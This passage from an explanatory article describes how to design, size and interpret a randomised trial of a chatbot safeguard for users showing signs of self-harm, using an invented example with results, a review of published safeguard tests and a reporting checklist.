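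An easier check is to keep randomising individuals but give the safeguard to a quarter of users in some regions and three-quarters in others. If default users do worse in the regions where more people have the safeguard, the crisis lines are probably overloaded. The company in this example enrols only a small share of distressed users, few of whom know each other, so it randomises individuals.

### How many users the trial needs

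The company wants to detect a fall in serious self-harm from 6 to 5 per cent. It wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of that size, with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The number of users needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. Without rounding, the squared term is about 7.85, so

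n = 7.85 × (0.0564 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 8,150

Four groups need about 32,600 people in total. The company enrols 36,000, or 9,000 per group, because it will lose touch with some of them.

A one-sided test would need about 6,420 people per group, but it could not show that the safeguard does harm. Detecting a fall half as large, from 6 to 5.5 per cent, would take about 34,000 people per group.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5 per cent for new claims about AI's effects, which would require about 13,800 people. It allows a looser level for pre-registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group, so 5 per cent is defensible here.

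Finding 36,000 people is the harder problem. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. At that rate, a company with 10 million weekly users would flag 15,000 people a week. If one in ten joined the trial and no one was flagged twice, enrolment would take 24 weeks. With 100,000 weekly users, it would take about 46 years. A small company would have to join with others or choose a more common outcome.

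### Reading the results

After 90 days, the company has outcomes for 8,500 people in each group. Serious self-harm occurred in 459 people with ordinary resources (54 per 1,000), 510 with the default (60 per 1,000), 493 with the sham notice (58 per 1,000) and 425 with the safeguard (50 per 1,000).

| Comparison (invented) | Difference per 1,000 users | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard minus default | −10 | −16.9 to −3.1 |
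| Safeguard minus sham notice | −8 | −14.8 to −1.2 |
| Sham notice minus default | −2 | −9.1 to +5.1 |
| Default minus ordinary resources | +6 | −1.0 to +13.0 |
| Safeguard minus ordinary resources | −4 | −10.7 to +2.7 |

The company named the first comparison as its main one before the trial began, and the result is a clear reason to adopt the safeguard. The best estimate is 10 fewer people harmed per 1,000, though the data are compatible with a reduction as small as 3 per 1,000.

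The next two rows suggest that the safeguard's content matters. The safeguard did better than an equally long exchange about privacy, and there is little sign that the interruption helped by itself. But the interval for the sham notice includes a benefit of 9 per 1,000, so we can't tell from this trial what share of the improvement came from the content.

The fourth row should worry the company because serious self-harm was more common with its existing assistant than without it. Chance could explain the difference, but the true difference could also be as high as 13 per 1,000. It could be higher still if people assigned to ordinary resources secretly used other chatbots. If 20 per cent did, and those chatbots had the same effect as the default, the estimated increase among people who would otherwise have used no chatbot would rise from 6 to 7.5 per 1,000.

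The last row shows that users may be slightly better or slightly worse off with the safeguarded assistant than with no assistant. The company can say that the new version is safer than the old one, but not yet that its assistant protects people in distress.

The 500 people missing from each group could change these results. Among the people who were followed up, 85 fewer were seriously harmed with the safeguard than with the default. If 6 per cent of the missing default users (30 people) were seriously harmed, the safeguard would lose this advantage only if 115 of its missing users, or 23 per cent, were seriously harmed. That seems unlikely if the two groups lost people for similar reasons. It would be much harder to rule out if far more people were missing, or if most of them came from one group.

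The safeguard also reaches only the users the classifier flags. Koko's classifier detected 64 per cent of crisis posts. If the company's classifier detects the same share of distressed users, and those it misses have a similar risk, a reduction of 10 per 1,000 flagged users amounts to 6.4 per 1,000 distressed users.

### When there is no group without the assistant

Most companies would leave out the ordinary-resources group because it is expensive and hard to recruit, and the decision to launch the safeguard doesn't depend on it. They would then know only that the safeguard reduces serious self-harm by 10 per 1,000 compared with the default.

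Let h be the number of harms per 1,000 that the default adds compared with ordinary resources. The safeguarded assistant then adds h − 10, so it is better than no assistant only if h is below 10. If h is 6, it prevents 4 harms per 1,000, and if h is 15, it adds 5. The safeguard could prevent as few as 3.1 harms per 1,000 relative to the default, in which case h would have to be below 3.1.

Outside evidence might narrow down h. An ideal study would cover similar users in distress, the same assistant, the same outcome and a similar period. No study described here comes close, but the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues is a useful start because it randomly assigned existing users to go without AI. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day group, and two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference was 0.16.

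Converting those figures into harms requires a strong assumption. Suppose that users' distress follows a bell curve and that the worst-off 6 per cent come to serious harm. If going without the assistant reduced everyone's distress by 0.10 standard deviations, the share harmed would fall to 4.9 per cent, so h would be 11. The reported p-value implies an interval of about 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations, which puts h between 1 and 19.

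The true h could easily be below that range. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being, which are probably closer to self-harm than loneliness is. Also, 84 per cent of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and people who rely on an assistant for comfort might lose or gain more by giving it up.

Other evidence is also mixed. In the pilot by Kuta and colleagues, people using ordinary ChatGPT improved more than people on a waiting list, which suggests that h might be negative. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) compared a single chatbot session to questionnaires alone and reports a lasting reduction in distress. But that chatbot was built for the purpose, so the trial measures something closer to Y(I) than to Y(D).

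By contrast, *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion app, for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, which the analysis corrects for statistically. People whose lives are getting worse may also turn to companions more, which could explain some of the association.

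Together, this evidence can't establish that h is below 10. Even a good outside study might not be enough. Suppose one estimated h at 4, with an interval from −1 to 9. The safeguarded assistant would then appear to prevent 6 harms per 1,000 compared with ordinary resources. But combining the uncertainty of both studies gives an interval from −14.5 to +2.5 for the change in harms per 1,000, so the assistant might still add some harm.

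The company could instead run a small group without the assistant. With 500 people in that group, the interval around h would extend about 20 per 1,000 on either side, which is too wide to be much use. If the true h were 6, the company would need about 25,800 people in that group and as many in the default group to have even a 50 per cent chance of ruling out an h of 10. Regulators or research funders may be better placed to pay for such a study, since its result would matter to several companies.

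### What published live tests have compared

Published tests of safeguards usually compare a product with its own default or with an older version. The Koko trial is one of the better examples, although it ran in 2017, before today's chatbots. Every participant in crisis saw a list of crisis services. The app also asked the treatment group how likely they were to use the services, and addressed the worries of those who said they were unlikely to, such as the fear that the police would come.

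Only 41 per cent of participants answered the follow-up hours later. Of those, 48.9 per cent in the treatment group and 39.8 per cent in the control group said they had used a crisis service. If we count everyone who didn't answer as not having used one, the figures are 20.5 and 16.1 per cent.

Both groups had the list, so the trial shows what the intervention added to the default. It had no sham condition, and Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledge that simply asking people about their plans may have had an effect. It also had no comparison group without the app, and it measured the use of services, not harm.

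*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* describes a similar trial on the Dutch national helpline's website in late 2022. Participants had severe suicidal thoughts but little interest in contacting the helpline. They received either a brief exercise about what kept them from contacting it or the usual advisory text.

AI companies have mostly published tests of what their models write, such as OpenAI's October 2025 tests. OpenAI tested the safety summaries and related updates of May 2026 on conversations designed to imitate dangerous situations. In long conversations, safe replies improved by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others. OpenAI also checked that users did not prefer replies without the summaries in ordinary chats, but it did not report whether fewer people came to harm.

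In December 2025, Anthropic described a more visible safeguard, a banner on Claude.ai that offers helplines and other human support when a classifier detects signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Anthropic published results for the models but not for the banner. In long test conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 per cent of scenarios, compared with 56 per cent for the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic ran these tests without the standing instructions that Claude.ai gives the model, so neither model was tested quite as users get it.

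In a harder test, each model continued real conversations in which older Claude models had sometimes responded badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91 per cent of them and Opus 4.1 in 36 per cent. Anthropic explains that the test measures recovery from a bad start, not how Claude would handle the conversation from the beginning.

Trials with real users have their own gaps. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang and colleagues, reports a trial of text and voice chatbots that used text-only default ChatGPT as its control rather than a group without AI. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the trial's registered questions, which also included how personal conversations compared with other tasks.

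*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested whether messages about AI's risks, shown during everyday chatbot use, changed the awareness and behaviour of 45 people. At a rate of 6 per cent, about three people in a group that size would come to serious harm, which is too few to show that a safeguard prevents harm. A study like this can still improve the safeguard's design.

### A reporting checklist

CONSORT is a widely used checklist for reporting randomised trials, and its extension CONSORT-AI adds 14 items for medical AI, such as the version of the algorithm. TIDieR is a checklist for describing a treatment in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines for trials that measure AI's effects on people, though nobody has tested whether following them improves research. A report on the company's trial could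 use eight items to cover most of what these documents require for the comparison.

- Name the main comparison in the title, for example "compared with the default assistant".
- Explain which decision the comparison informs, and why the other possible comparisons would not serve it as well.
- Describe every group in as much detail as the safeguard group, including the model version, existing protections, what triggers each message and any changes during the trial.
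- State the main outcome, the smallest difference worth having and the sample-size calculation, all fixed before the trial began.
- Show how many people the company flagged, invited, assigned and traced, with separate figures for each group after assignment.
- Report what each group actually used, and analyse people in the group to which they were assigned.
- Give the rate in every group as well as the differences, with intervals, and list all harms by group even if chance could explain them.
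- Disclose who paid for the trial and who controlled its design, analysis and publication.

The guidelines also provide a template for the conclusion, which requires researchers to name the comparison. The company would write, "Among flagged adults willing to give up the assistant for 90 days, assignment to the safeguard reduced serious self-harm by 10 per 1,000 (95% interval 3 to 17) over 90 days, compared with the default assistant. Applying this to other users requires further evidence."

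A reviewer can often spot a badly chosen baseline without seeing the data. One warning sign is a report meant to support a launch that compares the safeguard with something nobody would choose in practice, such as a retired model or one with its protections removed. Another is a report that describes the safeguard in detail but gives the alternative only a label, such as "standard model". It is also suspicious if the report gives a percentage reduction without the rate in each group, or uses test cases picked because the old version failed them.

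Reviewers should also compare the claimed effect with the room for improvement. If a general-purpose model already gives a crisis referral in 83 of every 100 relevant conversations, a safeguard can add referrals in at most 17 more. If a company reports that its safeguard added them in 60, the comparison group can't have been the model that people were using.
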